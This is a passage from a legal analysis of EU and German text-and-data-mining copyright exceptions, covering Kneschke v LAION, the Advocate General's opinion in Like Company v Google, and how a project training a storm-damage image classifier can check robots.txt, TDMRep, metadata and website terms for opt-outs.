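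### No opt-out and no contracting out

Rightholders can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3. Heise online's *AI Training* reports that the Hamburg appeal court confirmed this for section 60d. The court also held that the photographer was owed nothing for the use, because the legislature had chosen not to require payment.

Article 7(1) makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable, much as section 29A(5) does in the UK. If the Hamburg partner subscribes to a regional newspaper whose terms forbid data mining, its researchers can still mine the storm photographs. The newspaper may take measures to keep its servers secure, but Article 3(3) limits them to what is necessary for that purpose.

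Publishers can still set the price of access. In Verfassungsblog's *Lawful Access as a Gatekeeper for TDM in the EU* (2025), the legal scholars Tatiana-Eleni Synodinou and Giorgos Vrakas repeat a warning from the European Copyright Society that publishers might build the cost of mining into their subscription fees. Article 7(1) offers little help, since a high price isn't a contractual ban. Small institutions would suffer most because they have the least bargaining power. This is a minor problem for a collection that comes mainly from open web pages.

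### The photograph in Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke is a Berlin photographer who sells his pictures through stock agencies. In 2023, he found "heaps" of them in LAION's data and asked the association to remove them. LAION replied that it had no copies and "only maintains a database containing links to image files", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke then sued over a single photograph.

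LAION's software had downloaded the agency's watermarked preview of this picture in the second half of 2021, although the site's terms banned using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access it.

LAION's founders had set up the association only that July. They started from the database of Common Crawl, an American foundation that has been collecting web pages since 2008. LAION's software checked whether each description matched its picture and would discard, for example, a picture of a cat described as "roof damage after storm". Anyone can use the finished list of 5.85 billion addresses and descriptions free of charge, including to train image generators.

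Kneschke wanted an injunction to stop LAION copying his photograph to build training datasets. LAION disputed that he had taken the picture, so the judges looked at the raw files on his laptop and were satisfied that he had. LAION also argued that he had implicitly agreed to the copying, and that he was earning money from AI-generated images.

The regional court, the Landgericht Hamburg, relied on section 60d to dismiss his claim on 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed about section 60d and added that the general exception also applied, because the agency's opt-out had not been machine-readable.

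### Whether building a dataset is research

Kneschke's main argument against applying the research exception was that LAION hadn't done any research. He said it had gathered other people's pictures and descriptions, run existing software over them and published a table, and that any discoveries made with the table came later and elsewhere.

LAION replied that it had published its methods so that other researchers could follow and build on them. Its paper about the dataset appeared in September 2022, and other scientific works had cited it 1,403 times by April 2024. LAION said it also trained its own models to learn how to improve training.

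The LG Hamburg found that building the dataset was enough to count as research, so it didn't need to decide whether LAION also trained models. It defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. A step that produces no knowledge itself still counts if it is aimed at producing some later, and the research doesn't have to succeed. The court compared LAION's work to the data collection that precedes many empirical studies. It accepted as evidence of LAION's aim that the association had published the dataset free of charge, making it available to people researching neural networks.

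The comparison is convincing. Astronomers who spend ten years photographing the sky are doing research the whole time, even if nobody counts the galaxies until the end. But publishing a dataset for free is weak evidence of a research aim, because anyone can scrape a million pictures and upload a list of them that some researcher might find useful.

The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, gave better reasons. In its own summary, it described creating the dataset as methodical, verifiable and directed at later knowledge, and classed it as applied research. The law firm Bird & Bird's analysis, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, adds that the court took account of LAION's novel filtering methods, including the use of CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture and a text match. The court therefore saw the work as part of data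 science in its own right, not just as technical preparation for others.

This reasoning suits the storm project well. The team might write down what counts as "minor damage", have two people label each picture and record how often they disagree, all of which another researcher could check. It would be much harder to defend a folder of 200,000 pictures downloaded in case they came in useful.

### Companies that use the data

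Another objection is that a non-profit can collect data under a generous exception and then let companies use it. Kneschke alleged that a commercial provider had trained three of its services on LAION's dataset. LAION denied this for two of them and said the allegation was legally irrelevant in any case.

Both courts agreed that companies' use of the dataset was irrelevant. The LG Hamburg reasoned that companies also do research, even though the exception doesn't protect them, and that LAION's own activity was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away. The result might have been different if LAION had used the dataset to develop a commercial product. The appeal court thought that commercial use was simply a consequence of making results open to everyone, including companies, according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the picture-industry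 association CEPIC's English version of a court press release.

The courts were right about this. If they had ruled the other way, a university could lose the exception by publishing anything that a business found useful, and researchers who shared their work most openly would be most at risk.

The objection is also weaker when a non-profit releases links rather than image files. A company that uses LAION's list has to download the photographs itself, and those copies need their own legal basis. In the EU, this would normally be Article 4, under which photographers can opt out. The company does benefit from LAION's checking for free, but photographers have no right to be paid for that work.

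Some photographers will still feel they are subsidising an industry that competes with them. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether section 60d should cover open training datasets, and proposes new rules for the section and a form of compensation. For now, the German parliament has made research mining free of charge, and the courts can't add a fee.

### Why funding and staff ties were not control

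Kneschke also argued that LAION was too close to the AI industry to count as independent. One of its co-founders was head of machine learning operations at a private company, and another member was a research scientist there. According to Kneschke, the company's founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset. LAION admitted that the company had provided computing resources early on, but denied that it had given any money or received privileged access to the results.

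He also had a chat message from 28 September 2021, in which a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to finish a dataset quickly because an employee of a commercial AI provider had contributed $5,000. The co-founder suggested giving the employee the data even if the public release wasn't ready.

The LG Hamburg rejected the argument because Kneschke had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access for the exclusion to apply. Two members' jobs did not show that their employer controlled LAION's research, and he had not alleged that this employer had preferential access to the dataset. The $5,000 raised a harder question, because early access does look preferential. The court left that question open, since nothing suggested that the company involved had decisive influence over LAION.

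The appeal court also distinguished support from control. According to Bird & Bird, it held that a company did not gain structural control over the research agenda by providing computing power or paying $5,000. Some LAION members worked for large technology companies such as Google and Stability AI, but that would matter only if they controlled the association on behalf of their employers.

This is a sensible reading of "decisive influence", although it may miss some real dependence. Suppose a small institute does all its training on one company's servers and would have to close without them. The company has no vote in the institute, but the director would probably hesitate to refuse its requests. A court could regard this as decisive influence, and nothing in the LAION rulings prevents that. However, a photographer would rarely have evidence of it, because the contracts and emails are private.

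### The three-step test

An exception must also pass the three-step test. Kneschke argued that generative AI would absorb photographers' work on a massive scale and then replace the photographers or undercut them with free pictures.

The LG Hamburg discussed the test under the general exception, but the same test applies to Article 3. The court distinguished building a dataset from training a model and from using that model to generate pictures. Only the first was at issue, and comparing a photograph with its description doesn't reduce anyone's sales. The judges thought it impossible to predict, when someone builds a dataset, what a future model will produce. They added that nobody can ever rule out later competition from AI, so a court that counted it at this stage would have to prohibit text and data mining altogether.

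The more convincing argument is that each act of copying needs its own justification, so photographers can challenge training when it happens. The point about prediction isn't very persuasive, since people who build a dataset for training image generators have a fair idea of what it will lead to.

According to Bird & Bird, the appeal court found that the exception was a special case because the statute limited its scope, and that building a dataset for internal analysis didn't compete with selling or licensing photographs. On the final step, it weighed Kneschke's interests against the technical need for the copying and LAION's non-commercial purpose. It also stressed that the law had given him a chance to opt out.

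That last reason applies only to the general exception. Photographers can't opt out under Article 3, so a court applying the test to the research exception alone would need another way to justify the burden on them. It could cite the small number of organisations that qualify and the expectation in the Directive's preamble that harm to rightholders will be minimal.

The storm classifier should pass without much difficulty, since it doesn't compete with any photograph. An agency could object that it loses a fee for AI training rights, but that can't be decisive, because every exception costs somebody a possible licence fee for the use it permits.

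### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Hamburg rulings are not final. Kneschke confirmed in December 2025 that he was appealing to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, as Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*. The court heard the case on 3 September 2026.

Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not any later training. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION hadn't been mining data, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and the software had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining.

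Kneschke's argument is hard to reconcile with the German Act, which defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. In any case, LAION repeated the comparison billions of times. But the German definition has to follow the Directive. Koch said that his court must refer any open questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, which could delay a final ruling for a long time.

The Federal Court of Justice will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Even a complete victory for LAION might not settle what counts as research. The appeal court relied on two exceptions, either of which would be enough to defeat the claim, so the federal judges could uphold its ruling under the general exception without addressing section 60d.

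The Hamburg partner also needs Article 3 to cover training, which it will mostly do itself. Neither court had to decide whether it does, because comparing pictures with descriptions already counted as mining. But Hogan Lovells report that the appeal judges refused to limit the mining exceptions to traditional data analysis, because the legislature had wanted to make machine learning possible.

A Hungarian publisher's case against Google, now before the Court of Justice, provides further support. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the Court independent advice, concluded that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports. The Directive defines mining once for both articles, so his reasoning should apply to Article 3 too. The Court often follows such advice but doesn't have to.

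### Does lawful access mean an open page or an authorised upload?

Lawful access was easy to establish in Kneschke's case. The LG Hamburg followed the German legislature's explanation that a work is lawfully accessible if it is freely available on the internet. The agency had permission to show the preview, and Kneschke didn't dispute the point. The judges therefore didn't have to consider a picture posted without permission, such as an agency's photograph on a stranger's blog.

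According to Verfassungsblog, lawful access under the Directive's preamble includes access through the owner's consent, access by other lawful means and access to content that is freely available online. Taken literally, the last category includes the picture on the blog, because anyone can open the page.

Several older rulings support the opposite view. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the exception for private copying doesn't cover copies from an unlawful source, even if the user doesn't know the source is unlawful. It later took a similar approach to libraries lending digital books. If the same rule applies to mining, Hamburg has to know where every picture came from. Rosati's view, that access is lawful only if the owner or the law authorised the publication, would lead to much the same result.

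Synodinou and Vrakas suggest a compromise in which researchers could treat freely available material as lawful by default but would have to avoid anything obviously illegal, such as a collection of copyrighted e-books on the dark web. Szpunar seems to take a similar position. According to KIberblick, he would bar developers from using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and articles). He was writing about Article 4, but its access condition is almost the same as the research exception's.

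The compromise is the better interpretation. If every upload needed the owner's permission, the preamble would hardly have needed a separate category for freely available content, because the consent category would already cover most of it. The *ACI Adam* ruling also concerned people who copy music or films to enjoy them, which is not why researchers keep training images. A pirated copy made for enjoyment can easily replace a sale. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, though, the stricter reading remains a real possibility.

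The strict reading wouldn't ruin the storm project. If 6,000 of the 200,000 pictures turned out to be unauthorised reposts, the copies of those 6,000 would infringe copyright and the other 194,000 would be unaffected. Like Leeds, Hamburg can leave out sites that mainly repost other people's pictures. It should be especially wary of a wallpaper site showing a picture with an agency's watermark, since that picture is fairly obviously unauthorised, unlike an uncredited photograph on a council page.

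Getting around a technical barrier is riskier. The German music rights society GEMA sued the AI music company Suno, and a Munich court found that Suno did not have lawful access to songs it had taken from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported. Yet anyone could have listened to those songs online. The Hamburg partner should therefore not take an agency's full-size pictures if the site blocks saving. A ban on bots in the site's terms is different because, as with section 29A(5), owners shouldn't be able to turn a ban on mining into a condition of access.

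### The organisation or the purpose

Under Article 3, a court first considers the organisation that did the copying, and then whether the copying was for scientific research. The Directive doesn't require that research to be non-commercial. A British court applying section 29A would instead start with the purpose of the copying, whoever did it.

The German position is slightly less clear. Section 60d mentions non-commercial purposes, but only as one of three ways an organisation can qualify. Following the preamble to the InfoSoc Directive, the LG Hamburg considered whether LAION's particular activity was commercial and disregarded its structure and funding. LAION passed this test, so the court's approach did not affect the outcome. A public university that does some paid work should be able to rely on its public-interest mission instead, whether or not the individual project is commercial.

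The two tests give different answers for several of the people who might want to build a storm classifier:

| Who copies the pictures | Section 29A CDPA (UK) | Article 3 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student at a public university | Probably yes | Probably yes, as part of the university |
| University team whose sponsor gets an exclusive licence | Risky, because one purpose may be commercial | Probably yes, unless the sponsor has decisive influence over the university |
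| Start-up running a purely scientific study | Possible, with good evidence | No |
| Individual researching at home | Yes, if the research is non-commercial | No, but section 60d of the German Act covers non-commercial researchers |
| Council sorting residents' photographs | Probably no, because this is a service and not research | No, because a council is not a research organisation |

The EU test can be unfair to a scientist who works for a company, but it is easier to apply in advance. An organisation usually knows whether it is a research organisation before it downloads anything, while motives are often mixed and can be hard to prove.

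### Where this leaves the Hamburg partner

If the Hamburg partner is a public university or a non-profit research institute, it can rely on Article 3, through section 60d, to download the photographs and train the classifier. Training is the weakest point because no German ruling on the research exception has directly addressed it, but there are good arguments that the exception covers it. If the partner is a company, it can't use Article 3, even if it works with a British university.

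Hamburg has more freedom than Leeds to accept sponsorship. Suppose an insurer pays €150,000 and receives an exclusive licence to use the classifier. The licence looks like preferential access, but the insurer doesn't control a public university by funding one of its projects. The exclusion requires both control and preferential access, so it wouldn't apply. An institute that the insurer had founded and controlled would probably be excluded. The work must still be research. If the scientific questions are already answered and the university is only retraining the classifier for the insurer's claims department, Article 3 no longer applies.

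Hamburg should also download its own copies of the pictures from the web instead of receiving the collection from Leeds, because Article 3 can't authorise a transfer that section 29A(2) forbids. Leeds can send Hamburg the list of addresses, but Hamburg will need its own subscription for anything behind a paywall. It should keep the training on machines in Germany, since Article 3 doesn't cover copies on the rented American server.

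## Using the general EU exception and checking for opt-outs

If the Hamburg partner is a company, it can't use Article 3 of the DSM Directive and needs Article 4, the general exception for text and data mining. Article 4 is open to anyone and doesn't exclude commercial use, so a company that sells software to insurers could copy images to train the storm classifier for its product. However, photographers and agencies can opt out, and the company has to check whether they have. Germany implements the exception in section 44b of its Copyright Act.

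### What the exception allows

Article 4 covers copying works and extracting material from databases for text and data mining, as long as the miner has lawful access. The mining doesn't have to be for research, and the miner needn't credit anyone. A German city could therefore rely on Article 4 to sort residents' storm photographs, although it isn't a research organisation. A company in Leeds couldn't do the same, because the UK has no equivalent exception. Universities can use Article 4 as a fallback, as LAION did, but they gain little from it if Article 3 already applies.

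The company may keep its copies only as long as it needs them for mining, and section 44b expressly requires it to delete them after that. Months of labelling and repeated training runs fit easily within this limit. Keeping the folder is harder to justify once the classifier is finished. The company might be able to keep it if it has a firm plan to retrain the classifier after next winter's storms, but not just because the pictures might be useful someday.

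The law firm CMS warns in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* that the LAION case might have gone differently if the dataset had stored the pictures permanently, or if the use had been purely commercial. Article 4 doesn't require a non-commercial purpose, so a commercial purpose can't by itself rule it out. But the Hamburg appeal court counted LAION's non-commercial status in its favour when applying the three-step test, so a company would have one fewer argument.

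Article 7(1) stops publishers from using contract terms to block mining under Article 3, but not under Article 4. If the company subscribes to a picture agency and accepts terms that forbid mining, it will break the contract by mining, even if those terms don't count as a valid opt-out. It is often doubtful whether a visitor to an open web page has agreed to any terms.

### What an opt-out does

Under Article 4(3), the exception doesn't apply where the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". Gauci, in *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, identifies these two phrases as the cause of most of the problems. For material on the open web, the Directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate manner, and German law requires them.

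The exception doesn't cover a photograph whose owner has opted out. The owner doesn't have to give a reason or register the opt-out anywhere. The company can ask for a licence or leave the picture out, but if it copies the picture anyway, it infringes copyright. As with unauthorised reposts, a mistake about one picture doesn't affect the rest.

Someone other than the photographer often writes the opt-out. In Kneschke's case, the stock agency had written the reservation, and the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht held that it counted as his. According to CMS, the reasoning is that a photographer who sells through an agency agrees to let it market the pictures on its own terms. This is fair, because most professional photographs reach the web through somebody else's site.

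The Hamburg judges looked at the agency's site as it was when LAION downloaded the picture. So if a newspaper adds an opt-out a month after the storm company's download, the first copy remains lawful. Later copies are less clearly lawful, because resizing the picture and loading it into memory are new acts of reproduction, and the owner has by then reserved the right to reproduce it. It would be odd if an opt-out could interrupt a training run halfway through, but it seems reasonable to check for opt-outs again before retraining the classifier a year later.

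### Can a sentence in the terms of use be machine-readable?

The agency's terms had banned automated access since at least January 2021, according to Technology's Legal Edge, and gave downloading, indexing, scraping and caching as examples. Any person reading the terms would have understood that they barred LAION's software. The dispute was about whether the software could have recognised the ban.

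Pesch (2025) notes in *The case of LAION* that the regional court's 2024 judgment was the first in Germany, and probably in Europe, on mining for machine learning. The judges didn't need to rule on the opt-out, because LAION won under the research exception, but they leaned towards accepting it. They thought natural language could be machine-readable because language models can now interpret ordinary text. They also thought it inconsistent to let developers train ever better text-reading software on other people's work without expecting them to use such software to read an opt-out.

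The appeal court rejected the same opt-out in December 2025. It held that software must be able to interpret the text, as well as capture it, so that an automated process can leave the protected content alone. Software could easily capture the agency's wording, which was in the site's source code as well as its terms. But Kneschke hadn't shown that software in the second half of 2021 could interpret it, and the court noted that generative AI systems with that ability only came out in late 2022. The terms also never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer, as the judges did, that they covered it.

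The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest, because both considered whether a machine could interpret the words. The appeal court judged this by what machines could do on the date of the download, so its ruling is much less useful to anyone copying pictures now. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. A company that can train an image classifier in 2026 can also use a language model to read a page of terms, so it should assume that a clear ban in plain English counts as an opt-out.

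LAION's argument on appeal would still help such a company. LAION said a restriction should count only if software can find, understand and classify it without any risk of error. Terms of use are often hard to interpret. A site may ban "commercial scraping" but allow "indexing", or put its rule about images in a separate document. However, requiring no errors at all would be too strict, because lawyers can disagree about the same clause. The Directive's preamble also weakens LAION's argument, because it lists the "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among the machine-readable means.

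Courts elsewhere are split as well. According to Open Future, a court in Amsterdam held in 2024 that owners don't have to use any single technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the opt-out in practice. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous to owners, holding that a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough to opt out. Neither case concerned AI training. The German Federal Court of Justice may say more when it rules on the LAION case.

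### Who has to prove what

A company that relies on Article 4 has to prove that there was no valid opt-out. Proving that something didn't exist is difficult, so, according to CMS, the appeal court requires the copyright owner to first state that there was an opt-out and explain what form it took, including, where relevant, why it was machine-readable. The company then has to respond.

Kneschke could point to the wording but couldn't show that software at the time was able to interpret it. That was a lot to ask of a photographer, because the people who run a crawler (software that visits and downloads web pages) know far more about what it can interpret. This difficulty will matter less for recent downloads, since current software can clearly interpret English.

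Suppose a newspaper sues the storm company in 2029 over a picture the company downloaded in December 2026, and produces an old settings file that blocked all crawlers. The company has the burden of proof. If it saved its own copy of the file on the day of the download, it can show whether the block was in place then. Without that copy, it may have no evidence to rebut the newspaper's claim.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

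*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had run an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, Gemini's summary included a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned. Like Company relied on the right that Article 15 of the DSM Directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

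A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to reject those two as inadmissible because they were hypothetical. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises his reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher's right wouldn't cover it.

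Advocate General Szpunar still answers the hypothetical questions, for completeness (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He finds that developers reproduce works both when they prepare training data and during training itself. After examining the wording, context and purpose of the Article 4 exception and each part of the three-step test, he concludes that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. But he warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

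KIberblick sets out two limits on the permission. One is lawful access, which means developers must avoid obviously illegal sources and must not get around technical protection. The storm company therefore can't bypass a newspaper's paywall or an agency's block on scraping.

The other limit is the opt-out. Szpunar names robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit, as a common way to opt out. He also accepts Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put in that file to keep their content out of Google's AI training. He thinks even a reservation in a website's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This test is close to the Hamburg appeal court's, but it favours the owner much more when applied to today's software. He adds that common standards would be ideal.

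The rest of the opinion concerns Gemini's answers. A chatbot can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall to fetch an article, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. It may repeat the facts. None of this affects the storm classifier. But Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly consent to chatbots reusing them. Photographers could adapt that reasoning if a company claimed that an open web page amounts to permission.

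The opinion doesn't bind the Court. The judges have begun to deliberate but haven't set a date for their judgment. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they won't answer the training questions, and his most useful passage for the storm company will remain one adviser's view. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, also urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the case were unclear.

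Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. He objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and says no competition authority has found that they can. Photographers have even less bargaining power, because a company that needs 200,000 pictures of damaged buildings won't negotiate over one when it can use another. This is a good reason to doubt that opt-outs will bring photographers much income, though photographers can still use them to refuse the use of their pictures.

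### Does mining include training?

Some lawyers think the exception was never meant for AI training. According to the law firm William Fry, Like Company argued that training falls outside it because it causes economic harm and wasn't done for genuine scientific research. The second point is weak, since Article 4 doesn't require research. IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) makes a broader claim in its title. The strongest version of the argument is that mining means learning something about a collection of works, whereas a generative model uses the works to learn how to make more like them. The EU also adopted the Directive in 2019, before most legislators had thought much about image generators.

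Hardly any of this applies to the storm classifier. Image classifiers were already common in 2019, so legislators who wanted to encourage machine learning can't have overlooked them. Unlike a generative model, a classifier doesn't produce pictures. Training it means finding correlations, which the Directive's definition of mining explicitly mentions. The Hamburg appeal court read that word broadly, holding that a match between a picture and its description was a correlation, or at least another kind of information that mining can produce. Whether the label "damaged" fits a picture is almost the same question as whether a description matches it.

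*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat blog, goes further and argues that the Directive's definition covers both building a training collection and copying the data while developing an algorithm that estimates "class labels". The storm project fits this description fairly closely.

One version of the objection does apply to classifiers, because Rosati's point that training involves copying beyond what analysis needs doesn't depend on what the model produces. If a court accepted it, the exception might cover checking and sorting the 200,000 pictures but not the thirty training passes through them. The Hamburg appeal court didn't rule this out, since it expressly left open the question of training generative models. But analysis is hard to separate from training here, because a classifier analyses the pictures by adjusting its weights. In the Munich case *GEMA v OpenAI*,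 the court was concerned with memorisation, and Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that the exceptions cover training that doesn't lead to memorisation. The company therefore has a good case under Article 4, though not a certain one.

### How many pictures would opt-outs remove?

The best-known measurements come from text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common AI training datasets. In C4, a large collection of web text, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the material overall and 28% among the most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms restricted crawling for 45% of the whole collection.

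If the same rates applied to the storm collection, robots.txt would remove 10,000 of the 200,000 pictures and the terms would remove 90,000. The company could lose tens of thousands of photographs, depending on how the argument about plain language is settled. The true figures for images might be different, and they have probably risen since 2024. The storm collection also relies heavily on news sites and picture agencies, which have more reason to opt out than most websites, so 28% seems a better guess than 5% for robots.txt.

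Losing that many pictures could also skew the classifier. If most newspapers opt out and most councils don't, the remaining pictures may show more fallen trees on public roads and fewer wrecked homes. The company could license pictures from one agency to fill the gap, which would cost money but might take less work than checking thousands of doubtful sites for usable pictures.

### Checking the signals

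Checking for one signal is not enough, because owners use several that work in different ways. Besides the older methods, Open Future lists the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), designed for Article 4 opt-outs, and newer additions to robots.txt from the internet company Cloudflare and the RSL Collective, a publishers' group. The company's software can check for most of these signals automatically.

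| Signal | Where to look | What an opt-out may look like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The website's top level, and that of the server holding the image | `User-agent: *` followed by `Disallow: /` | Covers addresses on one server, wherever else the picture appears |
| Page headers and tags | The server's reply and the page's code | `noai` or `noimageai` | Informal labels that many sites don't use |
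| TDMRep | A file at `/.well-known/tdmrep.json`, the server's reply or the page's code | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Only someone who controls the website can set it |
| Embedded metadata | Inside the image file | A "data mining" field marked as prohibited | Resizing or uploading the picture often removes it |
| Website terms | Usually a link at the bottom of the page | "You may not use bots to download content" | Software has to interpret ordinary language |

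The robots.txt file is a sensible first check because the company can read it without loading anything else. A newspaper's photographs are often on a different server from its articles, and each server has its own robots.txt, so the software should check both. If the file doesn't exist, the site hasn't opted out this way. If the server fails to respond properly, the technical standard for robots.txt requires crawlers to assume that the whole site is off limits.

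Many robots.txt files block particular crawlers by name. Suppose a regional newspaper blocks Google-Extended and OpenAI's crawler but allows all others. Strictly speaking, it hasn't reserved its rights against a small company in Hamburg, but it plainly doesn't want its work used for AI training, and a judge might well treat the block as an opt-out. Leaving the site out means losing a few pictures but avoids the dispute.

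Next, the software can load the page and look for headers, tags and TDMRep. An opt-out may cover only some uses. Cloudflare's system, for example, has separate signals for AI training, use in AI answers and search. A refusal of AI training covers a classifier, but a refusal of search alone probably doesn't. The standard metadata field for photographs lets an owner prohibit all data mining, all machine learning or only generative AI training. A photographer who prohibited only generative AI training hasn't expressly reserved the right to train a storm classifier.

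Reading the terms is the slow part. If the pictures come from 50,000 websites, a person spending three minutes on each would need 2,500 hours. A language model can do this much faster, but the company should check its work, for example by having two people read the terms of 500 randomly chosen sites. If the model missed a ban on ten of them, it has probably missed about 1,000 in the whole collection. The company could then improve the model's instructions, or exclude every site whose terms the model marked as unclear.

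The software checks embedded metadata last because reading it involves copying at least part of the file. The metadata is usually near the beginning, so the software can request the first few kilobytes and stop if it finds an opt-out. Even this may technically be a reproduction, but a company that looks for an opt-out and obeys it is unlikely to face serious legal trouble.

The software should run all these checks on the day of the download and record the results in a dated log. An entry for one picture might contain its ID, the addresses of the page and the image, the exact time, the result of each check and the version of the model that read the terms. The company should also save the robots.txt file and the terms, because a record of "no opt-out found" proves little on its own. At 20 kilobytes per site, the saved files for 50,000 websites would take up about one gigabyte, much less than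 the photographs.

### The same photograph on another website

A website's opt-out covers only that site, but copies of its photographs may appear elsewhere. Suppose a freelance photographer photographs a church that has lost its steeple. She blocks crawlers on her own site, but she has also licensed the picture to a newspaper that doesn't block them, and a local blogger has copied it without permission. The company's software would correctly skip her site and then download the same picture from the newspaper.

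The law firm Garrigues points out that robots.txt only helps owners who control a web domain. It doesn't protect pictures that other people have copied into catalogues, marketplaces or social networks, and small-scale creators may have no site of their own. Embedded metadata can solve this in principle because it travels with the file, but a newspaper's software may remove it when shrinking the picture.

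It isn't clear whether the opt-out on the photographer's own website covers the newspaper's copy of her picture. Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, which suggests that her reservation applies wherever the company finds the picture. But the opt-out has to be machine-readable so that mining can run automatically, and a crawler visiting the newspaper's site can't detect a setting on hers. The second argument seems stronger where the company had no way of knowing about the opt-out. The Hamburg courts didn't have to decide this, since LAION took Kneschke's picture from the site that carried the reservation.

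The company can't rely on that argument if its own records show the opt-out. When its software finds several copies of a photograph, the company should check all of their addresses and drop the picture if any of them carries an opt-out. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will find identical copies but not resized or cropped ones, so the company also needs software that compares what the pictures look like. These checks will still miss an opt-out on the photographer's own site if the crawler never visited it.

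A better system would attach the opt-out to the photograph itself. TDM·AI, another protocol on Open Future's list, links the owner's declaration to a code computed from the content, so that software could recognise a picture wherever it appeared. But this works only if photographers register their pictures and developers look them up. Until both become normal, pictures can still end up in training data even when the photographer has opted out correctly.

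### Whether the AI Act adds anything

The law firm REVERA notes that the EU's AI Act refers directly to the mining exceptions. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

These duties don't apply to the storm classifier, because a general-purpose model has to be capable of a wide range of different tasks and this one does a single job. The European Commission's guidelines also give a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations for training, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. The storm classifier generates none of these. A common type of classifier needs about 25 billion operations to learn from one picture once, so 5.4 million such steps take around 10¹⁷ operations,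 several hundred thousand times below the threshold.

The company must still respect opt-outs, because Article 4 itself makes this a condition for models of every size, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so. According to KIberblick, Szpunar points to the AI Act's training summaries as a way for owners to check that developers respect their opt-outs. A photographer who suspects the storm company of ignoring an opt-out has no such summary to check. The company could publish a list of the websites it used, which would be fairer to photographers but would also make it easier for them to sue.

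### Work on common standards

A short list of opt-out signals that everyone recognised would help both developers and copyright owners. In December 2025, the Commission was consulting on such a list for providers of general-purpose models. The list wouldn't bind the storm company directly, but a German court would probably consider it when deciding whether an opt-out was machine-readable.

The difficulty is agreeing on what the signals should mean. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to define a common vocabulary. By December 2025, its draft contained only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and the group hadn't agreed on either. Neither clearly covers a small image classifier. Keller, one of the draft's editors, fears that private companies will fill the gap and start charging crawlers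 for access to the open web.

Technology companies would rather leave the matter to international standards bodies. In *Copyright & AI*, a September article on an industry-backed website, Wham (2026) argued against making opt-out systems he considered flawed compulsory, and was still asking whether the Commission would do so. Two months later, KIberblick reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a joint robots.txt signal against AI training. Even if that signal is widely adopted, it will miss the same cases as every other signal attached to a website.

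The Directive is also under review. Article 30 sets June 2026 as the earliest date for the review, not a deadline, though heise online reported in December 2025 that the Commission was expected to present its findings by then. Szpunar was still using the original text of Article 4 in November. Any amendment would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so a company that collects storm pictures this winter will do so under the present rules.

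## Whether the trained classifier is itself a copy, and who may use it

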